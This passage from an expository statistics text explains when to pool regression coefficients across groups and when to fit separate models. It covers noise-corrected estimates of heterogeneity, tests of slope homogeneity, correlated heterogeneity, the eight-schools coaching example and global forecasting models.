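When the v's differ a lot, a single noisy group can dominate the plain averages in the formula. Stata's *xtrc* manual reports each firm's coefficients and standard errors from a joint fit to 20 years of data on five firms, with investment as the outcome and market value and capital stock as inputs. The market value coefficients have a variance of 0.00113 and an average squared standard error of 0.00081, which gives τ̂ = 0.018. One firm contributes three quarters of that average squared standard error. Without it, τ̂ rises to 0.032,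 and the variance of the coefficients goes from 1.4 times the average squared standard error to almost five times. Estimators that give more weight to precisely estimated groups are less affected by a single noisy group.

### Several coefficients at once

With k coefficients per group, the variance becomes a matrix and the same subtraction applies. Swamy (1970), in *Efficient Inference in a Random Coefficient Regression Model*, proposed an unbiased estimator of it:

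Ω̂ = Σ(bᵢ − b̄)(bᵢ − b̄)′/(N − 1) − ΣV̂ᵢ/N

Here bᵢ is the column of group i's coefficients, Xᵢ is the table of the group's inputs, and V̂ᵢ = σ̂ᵢ²(Xᵢ′Xᵢ)⁻¹ is the estimated sampling covariance matrix of bᵢ. The off-diagonal entries matter as much as the diagonal ones, because errors in one coefficient are usually correlated with errors in another. For instance, in the French experiment, an office whose control group did badly by chance appears to have both low employment without counselling and a large effect of counselling. The two estimates would be negatively correlated even if the true values were not. De Chaisemartin and Deeb remove this false correlation by subtracting the sampling covariance.

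In the matrix case, Ω̂ can assign a negative variance to some combination of coefficients. Some software avoids this by not subtracting the noise. Poi (2003) writes in *From the help desk* that Stata's command for this model ignored the final term of Swamy's formula, as did the extended command in the same article. The justification in Stata's manual is that the term becomes negligible in large samples. But in the 20-observation example, the command would report a variance of about 0.0725, more than three times the true one. A user on the Stata mailing list (Stata, 2003) noticed that the reported matrix was far from the true one in simulated data. Anyone who takes Ω̂ from a program should check whether the program has subtracted the noise.

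Restricted maximum likelihood instead chooses the most probable Ω among matrices without negative variances. *Reduction of Restricted Maximum Likelihood for Random Coefficient Models* (2018) shows that it needs only summary statistics from the separate regressions. Some groups' inputs vary too little to fit a separate model. Analysts often drop these groups, but the average coefficient then describes only the groups with enough variation, as *Mean Group* points out. The estimator in *Fast Moment-Based Estimation for Hierarchical Models* (2015) can keep these groups because it uses the combinations of coefficients that each group's data do determine.

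The last step is to estimate x′Ωx, the error that pooling adds to a prediction from inputs x. An analyst can do this without looking at individual coefficients by giving the same x to all N separate models, taking the variance of their predictions, and subtracting the average of x′V̂ᵢx. The result is x′Ω̂x. Its average over the inputs expected in use estimates the error added by pooling, and the average of x′V̂ᵢx over those inputs estimates the error added by fitting separately. Pooled forecasts have the smaller estimated error when the first average is smaller. If the differences in coefficients are related to the inputs, x′Ωx overstates the error added by pooling.

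### What widens or narrows the boxes

Short records are the most common cause of a wide spread. When a group has barely more observations than coefficients, its inputs may by chance contain almost no independent variation, and its estimates can then be enormous. *Local Polynomial Estimation in Irregular Correlated Random Coefficient Panel Data Models* (2026) fits separate coefficients for industrial plants with four years of data each. The interquartile range of the coefficients on capital is 2.15 across all plants, but 1.39 across the half whose inputs determine the coefficients best. For intermediate inputs, the range falls from 1.19 to 0.93. Noise would make the spread shrink in this way as precision rises, though some of the reduction could reflect real differences between the two sets of plants.

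Collinear inputs (inputs that move together) have a similar effect on coefficients but affect predictions much less. Suppose a shop usually cuts prices and advertises in the same weeks, giving the two inputs a correlation of 0.9. The data then show their joint effect clearly but provide little information about how to divide it between them. With 20 observations and inputs of variance one, the sampling standard deviation of each coefficient rises from 0.22 to 0.51. When the price estimate is too high, the advertising estimate tends to be too low, so for typical inputs the errors offset each other and the average prediction error from estimation stays at 2σ²/n, or 0.1. Two very wide boxes may therefore be no evidence for or against separate models.

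Units also affect how wide a box looks. A slope per euro cent is a hundredth of the same slope per euro, so on a shared axis the inputs measured in the largest units have the widest boxes. Multiplying each coefficient by the input's standard deviation across all groups makes the boxes comparable between inputs. The multiplier must be the same for every group, because group-specific scaling changes the differences under study.

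Autocorrelated noise is a bigger problem because it makes the usual standard errors too small. In the earlier case with an autocorrelation of 0.5 in both input and noise, the actual sampling variance at n = 20 is about 0.083, but the usual formula gives roughly 0.05. Even if the true slopes were identical, subtracting 0.05 from the observed variance would leave 0.033, and the analyst would find τ̂ ≈ 0.18, more than the true heterogeneity in the main example.

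Shocks that hit all groups, like the earlier heatwave, have the opposite effect when the groups' inputs also move together. They shift the estimated slopes in the same direction, so the slopes differ less than their standard errors suggest. With a noise correlation of ρ between groups, the expected observed spread is τ² + (1 − ρ)v. For ρ = 0.5, τ = 0.15 and v = 0.05, it is 0.0475, and subtracting the full v gives a negative estimate even though the groups really differ.

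### Eight coaching experiments

In the 1970s, eight American high schools ran separate randomised experiments on coaching for the SAT, a college admission test. Donald Rubin analysed the results in 1981, and statisticians have used them as a teaching example since. *ebnm* (2021), which describes a statistical software package, lists the estimated effects, in test points, and their standard errors. Readers can calculate the last column of the table by hand.

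| School | Estimated effect | Standard error | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 1.83 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 0.00 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 0.45 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 0.00 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 0.93 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 0.37 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 1.06 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 0.06 |

The estimated effects range from −3 to 28, but sampling error alone could produce that spread, so it doesn't show that coaching worked in schools A and G and failed in C and E. The variance of the eight estimates is 109, and the average of the squared standard errors is 166. The difference is −57, and because a variance can't be negative, the estimate of τ², the variance of the true effects, is zero.

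Cochran's Q, a standard statistic in meta-analysis, leads to the same result with weights that reflect precision:

Q = Σ(bᵢ − b*)²/vᵢ

where b* is the average of the estimates weighted by 1/vᵢ, here 7.7 points. Each term measures how many standard errors a school lies from that average and squares the number. School A is 20.3 points above the average with a standard error of 15, which contributes 1.83. If all the true effects were equal, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with N − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom and would average 7. The actual total is 4.7, and equal effects would produce a larger value about 70% of the time. The estimates are, if anything, closer together than their standard errors would lead one to expect.

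The weighted estimate of τ² that many meta-analyses use, the DerSimonian–Laird estimator, is

τ̂² = (Q − (N − 1))/(Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ), with wᵢ = 1/vᵢ

and it too is negative here and becomes zero. *ebnm* fits a distribution to the true effects by another method and also obtains a single point, with no variation between schools.

Eight noisy estimates still leave a wide range of possible values for τ. Röver, Rindskopf and Friede (2023), in *How trace plots help interpret meta-analysis results*, fitted a Bayesian model with flat priors to the unrounded data. The most probable value of τ was 0, but the median was 5.2 and the 95% interval ran from 0 to 17.3. They also describe the Q-profile method, which gives an interval without priors. It adds each of many candidate values of τ² to every vᵢ, recalculates Q, and keeps the values for which Q falls in the central 95% of the chi-squared distribution.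 For the rounded figures in the table, this gives an interval for τ from 0 to about 16.

The break-even τ is roughly 13, the square root of 166. Both intervals extend beyond it, so each school's own estimate could still be more accurate than one shared effect. The shared effect is probably more accurate, though, because most of the plausible values of τ are well below 13. The test has little power with so few schools. If τ were 10, which is more than the average effect, Q would be significant at the 5% level only about one time in three.

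### Tests of equal coefficients

The oldest of the common tests compares how well two models fit. Let RSS₁ be the sum of squared residuals when groups have their own intercepts but share their slopes, and RSS₂ the sum when the slopes are separate too. With k slopes per group,

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/(k(N − 1))] / [RSS₂/(N(n − k − 1))]

SAS's *The PANEL Procedure* describes this kind of test as an extension of the Chow test from two regressions to N. If the slopes are equal, F averages about 1. With one slope, true differences raise that average to about 1 + τ²/v, so the break-even point corresponds to an F of about 2. The same value applies with several slopes when the forecasts use inputs similar to those in the data. The F test assumes that the noise variance is the same in every group. Pesaran and Yamagata (2005) warn in *Testing Slope Homogeneity in Large Panels* that the test is likely to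 do poorly if that assumption is false or if the inputs include past outcomes.

For the coffee shops, F is 27.9 on 2 and 3 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.01. The test correctly rejects equal slopes, even though pooling gave the smaller error. F is this large partly because the points happen to lie close to the separate lines, which gives an estimated noise variance of 2.2 when the true value is 16.

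Cochran's Q does not need equal noise variances. Meta-analysts often report it together with

I² = (Q − (N − 1))/Q

or zero if this is negative. I² estimates the share of the observed spread that comes from true differences, the last column of the table at the start of this section. *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the customary reading, in which 25%, 50% and 75% mark low, moderate and high heterogeneity. These labels can mislead, because I² depends on the amount of data. With τ fixed at 0.15, it rises from about 18% with ten observations per group to 90% with 400. For the choice between pooled and separate models this dependence is useful, as the two break even at an I² of about 50%.

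Q tests can give very small p-values when there are many groups. *From Local to Global* (2019) covers a natural experiment on fertility in many countries and years. Its Q tests have p-values of practically zero, which reflects the number of estimates as well as the size of the differences between them.

Swamy's test extends Q to several coefficients:

S = Σ(bᵢ − b*)′V̂ᵢ⁻¹(bᵢ − b*)

With long records and few groups, S follows a chi-squared distribution with k(N − 1) degrees of freedom if the coefficients are equal. For the five firms in Stata's manual, S is 604 on 12 degrees of freedom. The test includes the intercepts, so differences in the general level of investment alone could lead to rejection. The observed spread of the coefficients is about 1.4 times the average noise for market value, as calculated above, but about six times for capital stock. Firms could reasonably share a coefficient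 for market value but not for capital stock, and S alone does not show this difference.

S becomes unreliable when there are many groups with few observations each. Each term is divided by the group's own estimate of the noise variance, and groups where this estimate is too low by chance add far too much to the sum. If each group has ten observations, the model has one slope and an intercept, and the noise is normally distributed, S is inflated by about a third on average. For 200 groups with equal slopes, S would average about 265, above the 5% critical value of 233.

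Pesaran and Yamagata's solution is to estimate the noise variance from the residuals of the model with shared slopes, which leaves more degrees of freedom per group. They call the resulting sum S̃ and standardise it:

Δ̃ = (S̃ − Nk)/√(2Nk)

If the slopes are equal, Δ̃ follows a standard normal distribution when there are many groups with long enough records, so values above about 2 are evidence that the slopes differ. In simulations, the test worked with as few as ten periods and as many as 200 groups, as long as the inputs did not depend on past outcomes. When outcomes depend strongly on their own past values, the recommended version of the test uses resampling. The test detected different earnings dynamics among American workers, even those with similar education.

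Another family of tests, named after Jerry Hausman, compares the fixed-effects slope with the mean of the separate slopes. If the slopes vary but are unrelated to the inputs, both estimates are unbiased for the average slope, so the test cannot detect the variation, however large it is. The test suits an analyst who wants the average effect and worries about the weighting in the pooled model, but a forecaster cannot use it to determine whether the groups differ.

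All of these tests have the same problems as the standard errors they use. Raiola and Salish (2025), in *Detection Boundaries for Panel Slope Homogeneity Tests Under Small-Group Heterogeneity*, simulated 100 groups with equal slopes and autocorrelated noise. A version of the Δ test designed for autocorrelation rejected equality 57% of the time with ten periods, instead of the intended 5%, and 3.5% of the time with 100 periods. A different test, designed for shocks common to all groups, rejected it 49% of the time with ten periods and 5.6% with 100. With short series, an adjustment for dependence can be the largest source of false rejections.

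### When only a few groups differ

A test that adds up evidence from all groups can miss a large difference in one of them. In the example with 50 groups and 20 observations, suppose that 49 slopes are identical and one differs by 0.5. The odd group adds about 5 to the expected value of Q, but Q has a standard deviation of about 10 from chance alone, so the test would reject equality only about one time in eight. Yet for that group the pooled slope has a squared error of about 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the group's own estimate. With five such groups, the test would reject about six times in ten.

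Raiola and Salish work out the general relation for three standard tests, including Δ. If M of the N groups differ from the rest by an amount δ, the tests begin to have power when

Mnδ² is of the order of √N

The left side is the signal, which grows with the number of odd groups, the amount of data they have and the squared difference. The right side is the typical chance variation in the test statistic. The odd groups can therefore be a vanishing share of the total and still be detectable, but doubling the number of ordinary groups makes them harder to detect. The formula doesn't depend on whether the odd groups share one alternative slope or have many different ones. In simulations with 100 groups, the tests had substantial power when more than about ten groups differed.

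The effect of an undetected difference on the pooled slope depends on how M compares with √N. Raiola and Salish consider an analyst who fails to reject equality, pools the data and reports a confidence interval for the slope of the majority. If M is small compared with √N, any difference that escapes the tests is also too small to disturb this interval in large samples. If M is large compared with √N, some differences that the tests cannot detect shift the pooled slope by more than its standard error. The pooled slope is so precise that even a slight bias makes the interval wrong. An interval for the average slope over all groups can remain valid, provided the odd groups' inputs vary and move together in the same way as the other groups' inputs.

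The odd groups themselves may still get poor forecasts in either case. Many small differences and one large one can give the same estimate of τ². Leaving out one group at a time helps to distinguish the two. In a meta-analysis of aspirin after a heart attack, Röver and colleagues found a median τ of 0.20 on the log-odds scale, which fell to 0.094 without a single trial whose result was in the opposite direction. De Chaisemartin and Deeb also estimate a noise-corrected third moment, which is far from zero if a few sites lie well above or well below the rest. For the French employment offices, this estimate was too imprecise to show any such asymmetry.

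### Different coefficients and harmful pooling

Equal coefficients are a stricter requirement than pooling needs. In 1968 Carlos Toro-Vizcarrondo and T. Dudley Wallace proposed testing instead whether a restriction, such as a shared slope, lowers the mean squared error. Wallace added weaker criteria in a 1972 paper that Baltagi, Bresson and Pirotte (2008), in *To Pool or Not to Pool?*, cite. For one slope and groups with the same v, the criteria depend on

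λ = Σ(βᵢ − β̄)²/v

which is the amount that true differences add to the expected value of Q. (Many textbooks define λ as half of this.)

| What the pooled slope must achieve | Condition | With 50 groups, reject at the 5% level if Q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No bias for any group | λ = 0 | 66 |
| An error no larger than that of separate slopes for every weighted combination of the groups' slopes | λ ≤ 1 | 68 |
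| An average squared error no larger than that of separate slopes | λ ≤ N − 1 | 128 |

The middle condition is almost as strict as equality because it must hold for the combination that pooling distorts most, even if nobody needs that combination. The last condition restates the break-even point. If the slopes are random draws with variance τ², the expected value of λ is (N − 1)τ²/v, which is below N − 1 when τ² is below v.

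In the 20-observation example, λ is about 22 and Q averages 71. A test of equal coefficients would usually reject, but a test of the hypothesis that pooling does not raise the average error would almost never reject. Failing to reject that hypothesis does not prove that pooling is better. An analyst who wanted evidence at the 5% level before pooling would need a Q below about 72, which occurs in roughly half of such datasets. When Q is between 72 and 128, the data do not settle the question, and the simplest choice is to pool if Q is below 98, the value at which the estimates of τ² and v are equal.

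The French counselling experiment is probably a case where coefficients differ and pooling still helps. For the public programme, a test rejects equal effects across offices (p = 0.011). But that comparison included only about 36 job seekers per office on average. If half of them were offered counselling and a fifth found work, the sampling variance of an office's estimated effect would be about 0.018, roughly twice the estimated τ² of 0.0084. The national average would therefore estimate a typical office's effect more accurately than the office's own result.

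Petrol demand is the classic case in economics. Baltagi and Griffin (1997), in *Pooled estimators vs. their heterogeneous counterparts*, compared pooled and separate models for 18 OECD countries, using yearly data from 1960 to 1990. The models are dynamic, meaning this year's demand depends partly on last year's. Each country has only about 30 observations, and the inputs tend to move together over time, so the separate coefficients are bound to be noisy.

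Because the model includes last year's demand, sampling noise is amplified in the long-run effect of a price change, which is the figure economists usually care about. This effect equals the short-run coefficient divided by one minus the coefficient on last year's demand. With a short-run coefficient of −0.1, a coefficient of 0.8 on last year's demand gives a long-run effect of −0.5, and a coefficient of 0.9 gives −1.0. A modest sampling error in one coefficient can therefore make one country's long-run effect look twice as large as another's. Baltagi and Griffin found that the separate models gave widely scattered and sometimes implausible responses, and that the pooled models forecast demand more accurately in years left out of the estimation.

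## Why coefficients differ between groups

The spread that remains after subtracting the noise can have several causes. Groups may respond differently to the same input. The model may leave out a variable that affects some groups more than others. Or all groups may follow the same curve but have inputs in different ranges. An estimate of τ² does not distinguish these causes. An analyst can often remove the last two by adding the missing variable or fitting the curve, without giving any group its own coefficients.

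### One curve, three slopes

Suppose that y = x² in every group, without noise, and that the groups sit around x = 1, 2 and 3.

| Group | x | y | Slope of separate line | Intercept of separate line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.25, 1, 2.25 | 2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 2.25, 4, 6.25 | 4 | −3.8 |
| 3 | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 6.25, 9, 12.25 | 6 | −8.8 |

A line fitted to a short stretch of a curve has roughly the slope of the curve there, which for x² is 2x, so groups that cover different ranges of x get different slopes. More data from the same ranges would not bring the slopes together. The separate lines never miss by more than 0.17, while one straight line fitted to all nine points misses by up to 1.4, so an analyst who considered only straight lines would choose separate models.

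Yet a single quadratic model fits all nine points exactly, with three coefficients instead of six. If the outcomes were noisy, estimation error would add σ²/n to the quadratic's average squared error over these inputs and 2σ²/n to the separate lines' error. The separate lines also predict poorly when a group's inputs shift. At x = 3, group 1's line predicts 5.2, but the true value is 9. The true heterogeneity τ² thus depends on the model as well as on the groups. Here τ² is 4 for the slopes if the model is a straight line, and 0 for every coefficient if it is a quadratic.

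Groups 1 and 2 each have an observation at x = 1.5, and y = 2.25 in both. If the relation between x and y differed between the two groups, their outcomes at the same input would usually differ too. When the groups' inputs don't overlap, this comparison isn't possible. One curve and three separate lines can then fit equally well, and the analyst has to choose between them on other grounds.

Medical researchers can find that coefficients differ between hospitals when they combine data from several of them. Behrens, Nolde and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of these differences in *Distinguishing case-mix from context heterogeneity in prognostic regression model synthesis settings*. Case-mix heterogeneity arises because the hospitals treat different kinds of patients, while contextual heterogeneity means that comparable patients need different models at different hospitals. Case-mix heterogeneity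 can come from a curved relation or from an effect that depends on another patient characteristic. If a drug works better in older patients, its average effect is larger at a hospital with older patients, even though a given patient would respond the same way at either hospital. One model with the right curves and interactions can then serve both hospitals.

### Variables left out

An omitted variable can make slopes differ even when every group responds identically. Suppose that raising the price of coffee by one euro reduces every shop's sales by 10 packets a week, and that handing out flyers increases them by 20. One shop hands out flyers mostly when it cuts prices, so each euro off the price raises the probability of a flyer by 0.5. A model with price alone gives this shop a slope of −10 − 20 × 0.5 = −20. Another shop hands out flyers without regard to price, and its slope is −10. Adding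 flyers to the model gives both shops the same price coefficient.

If nobody recorded the flyers, the two slopes are still right for forecasting as long as each shop keeps its habits, but they give a manager the wrong estimate of what a price cut would do without a flyer.

The omitted variable can also be a trait of the whole group. For example, customers may react more strongly to price if a rival shop is nearby. The remedy is an interaction term that multiplies price by the distance to the nearest rival. It adds one coefficient for the entire chain, whereas separate slopes require one per shop.

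Some differences remain after such changes. Behrens and colleagues mention treatment protocols, measurement standards and the way care is organised as sources of contextual heterogeneity. If the analyst can't measure these, the model has to let coefficients differ between groups, either fully or through partial pooling. An unmeasured difference between patients at two hospitals looks the same as a difference between the hospitals, so how well the two can be separated depends on what the data contain.

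### Slopes that go with the inputs

Differences in slope distort a pooled estimate of the average effect most when the slopes are correlated with the level or variance of the groups' regressors. Econometricians call this correlation correlated heterogeneity. *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels* gives two examples. People who expect a high return to education are likely to choose more of it, and households with volatile incomes often differ from others in how much of their income they save.

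For example, shop D's manager changes the price often because customers hardly notice it, while shop E's manager rarely changes it because customers there react strongly.

| Shop | True slope | Variance of price | Weight in the pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | −4 | 0.9 | 90% |
| E | −12 | 0.1 | 10% |

With a separate intercept for each shop and equally long records, the pooled slope centres on 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−12) = −4.8, while the average of the two slopes is −8. In general, for one input,

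pooled slope = average slope + (covariance of sᵢ² and βᵢ)/(average of sᵢ²)

where sᵢ² is the variance of the input within group i. The last term is zero if the slopes are unrelated to these variances, however much the slopes differ.

Collecting more data does not help, because the weights stay the same. It makes the confidence interval more misleading by narrowing it around the wrong value. According to *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels*, the bias is negligible for inference only if the number of groups with such a relation grows more slowly than √N, and this condition becomes stricter as the records get longer.

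With one input and group intercepts, the pooled slope is an average of the group slopes with positive weights, so apart from noise it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Many economists also add an intercept for each period. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, show that some weights can then be negative, so the pooled coefficient can be negative even if the effect is positive in every group and period.

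*Broken or Fixed Effects?* (Gibbons, Suárez Serrato and Urbancic, 2019) replicated eight influential papers that used fixed effects. Effects differed significantly between groups in seven of them, and in six the average effect differed from the standard fixed-effects estimate by a statistically or economically significant amount.

### Models with past outcomes

Correlated heterogeneity is unavoidable when slopes differ between groups and the model uses last period's outcome as an input. Pesaran and Smith (1995) showed in *Estimating Long-Run Relationships from Dynamic Heterogeneous Panels* that pooling gives an unbiased estimate of the average coefficients if they differ randomly between groups and the model does not include past outcomes. If the model does include them, the pooled estimates are inconsistent, meaning that the error remains even with unlimited data, and can be highly misleading.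 They illustrated this with labour demand in 38 British industries over 30 years.

The bias arises because a shared slope leaves part of each group's response, (βᵢ − β)xₜ, in the error term. In a group with a steep slope, a high input raises the outcome by more than the shared slope predicts. If inputs change slowly, the input is likely to be high again in the next period, and the model underpredicts again. Last period's outcome was also high, so the regression attributes the difference to it.

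For example, suppose outcomes do not depend on their own past. The groups' slopes on the input have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and are unrelated to the input. The input has mean zero, variance one and an autocorrelation of 0.8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. With unlimited data, a pooled regression that includes last period's outcome estimates its coefficient as 0.23, although the true value is zero in every group. The coefficient on the input falls from 1 to 0.81. An economist would conclude that the outcome adjusts gradually to the input, but in every group it adjusts immediately.

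Pesaran and Smith proposed the mean group estimator, the plain average of the separate coefficients. In the example, each separate regression on a long record gives a coefficient near zero for the past outcome and recovers the group's own slope for the input, so the averages are accurate. For shops D and E, the estimator centres on −8.

If the groups are independent, the variance of the mean group estimator is the observed spread divided by the number of groups, with no need to separate true differences from noise. In the earlier example with 50 groups, 20 observations in each and an observed spread of 0.0725, the standard error is 0.038. When slopes are unrelated to the inputs, the mean group estimator can be more precise than the pooled slope, because the pooled slope may be determined largely by a few groups with highly variable inputs.

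The mean group estimator needs reasonably good separate fits, because a few extreme estimates can dominate the average. *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels* uses simulations to derive a rule of thumb that each group should have at least 2k + 1 observations, where k is the number of coefficients, including the intercept. For shorter records, it proposes a trimmed version of the estimator that shrinks the estimates of groups with too little variation in their inputs.

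Using past outcomes as predictors also biases the separate estimates when records are short. If the true coefficient on last period's outcome is 0.5 and a group has 20 observations, the separate estimate is too low by about 0.12 on average. The bias has the same sign in every group, so averaging across groups does not remove it. Unlike the bias from pooling, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of observations per group, n, grows.

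### A wrong average can be a good forecast

A pooled slope that differs from the average effect may still be the best shared slope for prediction. Shop D's price varies much more than shop E's, so an error in D's slope increases forecast error more than an equal error in E's. Least squares therefore moves the shared slope towards D's. The table shows the average squared error that a shared slope adds to the forecasts for the two shops, excluding noise and estimation error.

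| Shared slope | Prices vary as before | Both prices have a variance of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −8, the average slope | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| −4.8, the pooled slope | 2.9 | 13.1 |

With prices varying as before, the pooled slope adds about a third as much error as the true average slope. No other shared slope adds less error over this mix of shops and prices.

The same applies to models that include past outcomes. In the example above, forecasts that use the true average coefficients, 0 and 1, have a mean squared error of 0.50, of which 0.25 is noise. The pooled coefficients, 0.23 and 0.81, lower the error to 0.45. Last period's outcome has no effect on this period's, but it carries information about the group's slope.

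The pooled slope loses its advantage over the average slope when the relative amounts of price variation change. If the chain makes both managers vary their prices equally, the pooled slope adds 13.1 to the squared error, while the average slope adds only 8. For this reason, Pesaran and colleagues assume that inputs have the same distribution in the forecast period as in the data when they prove that the reduction in error from correlated heterogeneity never exceeds the error added by ignoring differences.

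A new pricing policy changes the mix by design. If both shops raise their price by one euro, together they lose 16 packets a week, but the pooled slope predicts a loss of 9.6. The mix also changes when a chain opens a different kind of shop or when some groups start to supply more of the data. A retailer who expects such changes has good reason to model the differences between shops, even if the pooled model has forecast well so far.

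### Plotting coefficients against group traits

An analyst can look for these causes by plotting the estimated slopes against characteristics of the groups. If the slopes rise or fall with the average level of the input, the relation may be curved. In the x² example, the slopes 2, 4 and 6 lie on a line when plotted against the group means 1, 2 and 3. If the slopes rise or fall with the input's variance, the pooled slope differs from the average slope. If they vary with a trait such as the distance to a rival, the model may be missing an interaction between that trait and the input.

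Groups in the plot should be weighted in proportion to 1/(τ̂² + v̂ᵢ), or roughly 1/v̂ᵢ if noise accounts for most of the spread, because a slope from a group with little variation in its input is very noisy. When the horizontal axis is the input's variance, the points form a funnel with the widest scatter on the left, even if the slopes are unrelated to that variance. A tilt in the funnel's centre, unlike the funnel shape itself, is a sign of correlated heterogeneity.

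If a trait explains part of the spread, adding its interaction to the pooled model lowers the remaining heterogeneity. In the example with τ = 0.15 and a break-even point of 44 observations per group, a trait that explained two thirds of τ² would raise the break-even point to about 133. Meta-analysts call this kind of regression meta-regression. Behrens and colleagues point out that it can identify only traits that someone has thought of and measured. When researchers try many traits, about one in twenty irrelevant ones will look significant at the 5% level.

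*Local Polynomial Estimation in Irregular Correlated Random Coefficient Panel Data Models* applies the method to 3,414 Chilean manufacturing plants observed from 1992 to 1995. Each plant has its own elasticities, the percentage changes in output associated with a 1% change in capital, labour or intermediate inputs such as materials and energy. With four coefficients and four years, the separate models fit perfectly and leave no residuals to test, so the study adds a fifth year. Swamy's statistic is about 119,000 on 12,580 degrees of freedom, more than nine times its expected value if all plants had the same elasticities. Part of the excess could come from shocks that last several years, because the statistic is calculated as if the noise were independent from year to year. The spread remains wide even among the plants with the most informative inputs.

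The study then regresses the elasticities on the determinant of each plant's table of inputs, which is close to zero when the inputs hardly vary independently. It gives more weight to plants with larger determinants and drops the tenth with the smallest.

| Input | Change in elasticity per unit of the determinant | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | −0.04 | −0.8 |
| Labour | −0.64 | −5.1 |
| Intermediate inputs | 0.62 | 3.0 |

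Plants whose inputs change least have higher labour elasticities and lower elasticities for intermediate inputs. An unweighted regression would be useless here, because the plants with the noisiest estimates would dominate it.

Plants with more variable inputs get more weight in a pooled model, so the pooled elasticity of intermediate inputs should be too high, and the estimates suggest that it is. A fully pooled model gives about 0.70. Giving each plant its own intercept lowers this to 0.49, probably because productive plants buy more inputs and produce more from them. The average of the plants' own elasticities is lower still, between about 0.2 and 0.3, depending on how many plants the study trims.

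The study provides good evidence that elasticities are related to how much inputs vary, but only weak evidence that pooling distorts the average. The average has a standard error of at least 0.14, and a joint test for the three inputs shows no significant difference between the average elasticities and those from the model with plant intercepts (p = 0.35).

### Separating case mix from context

Plotting one coefficient at a time is impractical with dozens of inputs, so Behrens and colleagues propose comparing groups at matched positions. They used 200 observations from one centre and 100 from the other in a trial of patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The outcome was a questionnaire score for how much the disease affects a patient's life, and the inputs were 38 measurements of lung function and physiology.

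A neural network first compressed each patient's 38 measurements into six numbers, which define the patient's position. It was trained so that patients in similar positions had similar relations between measurements and outcome. Around each position, the researchers fitted one local regression to data from the first centre and another to data from the second, and used the average of the two as a reference. If the reference varies between positions, it can create case-mix differences between the centres, but only if their patients are in different positions. Differences between a centre's regression and the reference at the same position count as context.

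The two centres had similar patients. Differences in case mix accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in fitted outcomes, while differences in context accounted for 18.6%. To check that the method does not attribute variation to context when the centres do not differ, the researchers shuffled the centre labels and repeated the analysis. The context share fell to about 1.4%. Context also accounted for 74% to 96% of the variation in the three most variable slopes.

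These results come from only two centres, and the six numbers lose some information. A linear regression on them explained 32% of the variation in held-out outcomes, while a regression on the original measurements explained 35%.

Centres that differ in context do not necessarily need separate models. A separate linear model for the smaller centre would have 38 inputs and 100 observations, and estimation error would add roughly 60% of the noise variance to its squared prediction error. About half of the contextual variation was a constant shift between the centres, which a shared model can capture with one extra intercept.

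## Global models flexible enough to represent group differences

A shared model with an added intercept for one of the two centres is still a global model, because a single fit to all the data estimates every coefficient. The same is true of larger additions, up to a neural network with millions of parameters. The bias from pooling therefore depends on the model as well as the data, as the x² example showed when one quadratic replaced three different slopes. A global model can give groups different responses if its inputs distinguish them, for example through an identifier, a measured trait or enough of the group's history. But estimating each addition can bring back the variance that pooling removes.

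### From one slope to a slope for every group

Suppose the coffee chain fits one model with an indicator for each shop, equal to 1 for that shop's observations and 0 for the others, and multiplies both the intercept and the price by it:

sales = Σ dᵢ(αᵢ + βᵢ × price) + noise

The sum of squared errors then splits into three parts, one per shop, and each coefficient appears in only one part. Minimising the total is the same as minimising each part alone, so the global model gives the same slopes as separate models, −4, −11 and −15, each still with a sampling variance of 8. Montero-Manso and Hyndman note this equivalence for linear forecasting models.

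The earlier interaction between price and the distance to the nearest rival is cheaper, with only two coefficients for all the slopes. Hydrologists do something similar when they give a model fixed descriptors of each river basin. In the one-slope setting, with p coefficients for the slopes of N groups, the average squared error of the slopes is

u(1 − p/N) + vp/N

where u is the variance of the true slopes that the traits leave unexplained. The table uses the earlier example with 50 groups, 20 observations in each, τ = 0.15 and v = 0.05.

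| How slopes can differ | Coefficients for the slopes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 0.023 |
| With a trait that explains two thirds of τ² | 2 | 0.009 |
| With one irrelevant trait | 2 | 0.024 |
| With 20 irrelevant traits | 21 | 0.034 |
| Freely, with an indicator for each group | 50 | 0.050 |

Giving the global model one useful trait cuts its error by more than half. One useless trait barely increases the error, but twenty make the model clearly worse than one with a single shared slope.

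### What a series' own history can supply

Forecasting models usually take a group's past outcomes as inputs, and these can replace a group identifier. Suppose each series follows its own straight line without noise. The next value is then twice the latest value minus the one before it, so one model with the coefficients 2 and −1 forecasts every series exactly, whatever its level and slope. If each monthly series also has its own seasonal pattern, the next value is the latest value plus the change between the same two months a year earlier. This rule needs 13 months of history but no series-specific coefficients.

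If the noise around the lines has variance σ², the two-value rule has an expected squared error of 6σ², because it relies on only two noisy values. Fitting a least-squares line to the last ten values and extending it to the next reduces this error to about 1.5σ². The resulting prediction is a weighted sum of the ten values, with the same weights for every series. An autoregressive model also predicts the next value from a weighted sum of past values, so one with ten lags (ten past values as inputs) can reproduce a separate line for each series.

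Other differences need a nonlinear model. Suppose the next value of series i is φᵢ times the latest value plus noise, and φᵢ differs between series. A separate model estimates φᵢ from the history as

φ̂ᵢ = Σyₜyₜ₋₁/Σyₜ₋₁²

and multiplies it by the latest value. The whole calculation is one formula that applies to any series. A neural network that approximates it can use a different φ for each series even though its own parameters never change.

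A network that reproduced the formula would also reproduce its estimation error, but a network trained on many series can be more accurate. The function of the history that minimizes average squared error pulls φ̂ towards values common in the training data, more strongly when the history is short. Empirical Bayes methods do the same with an explicit formula.

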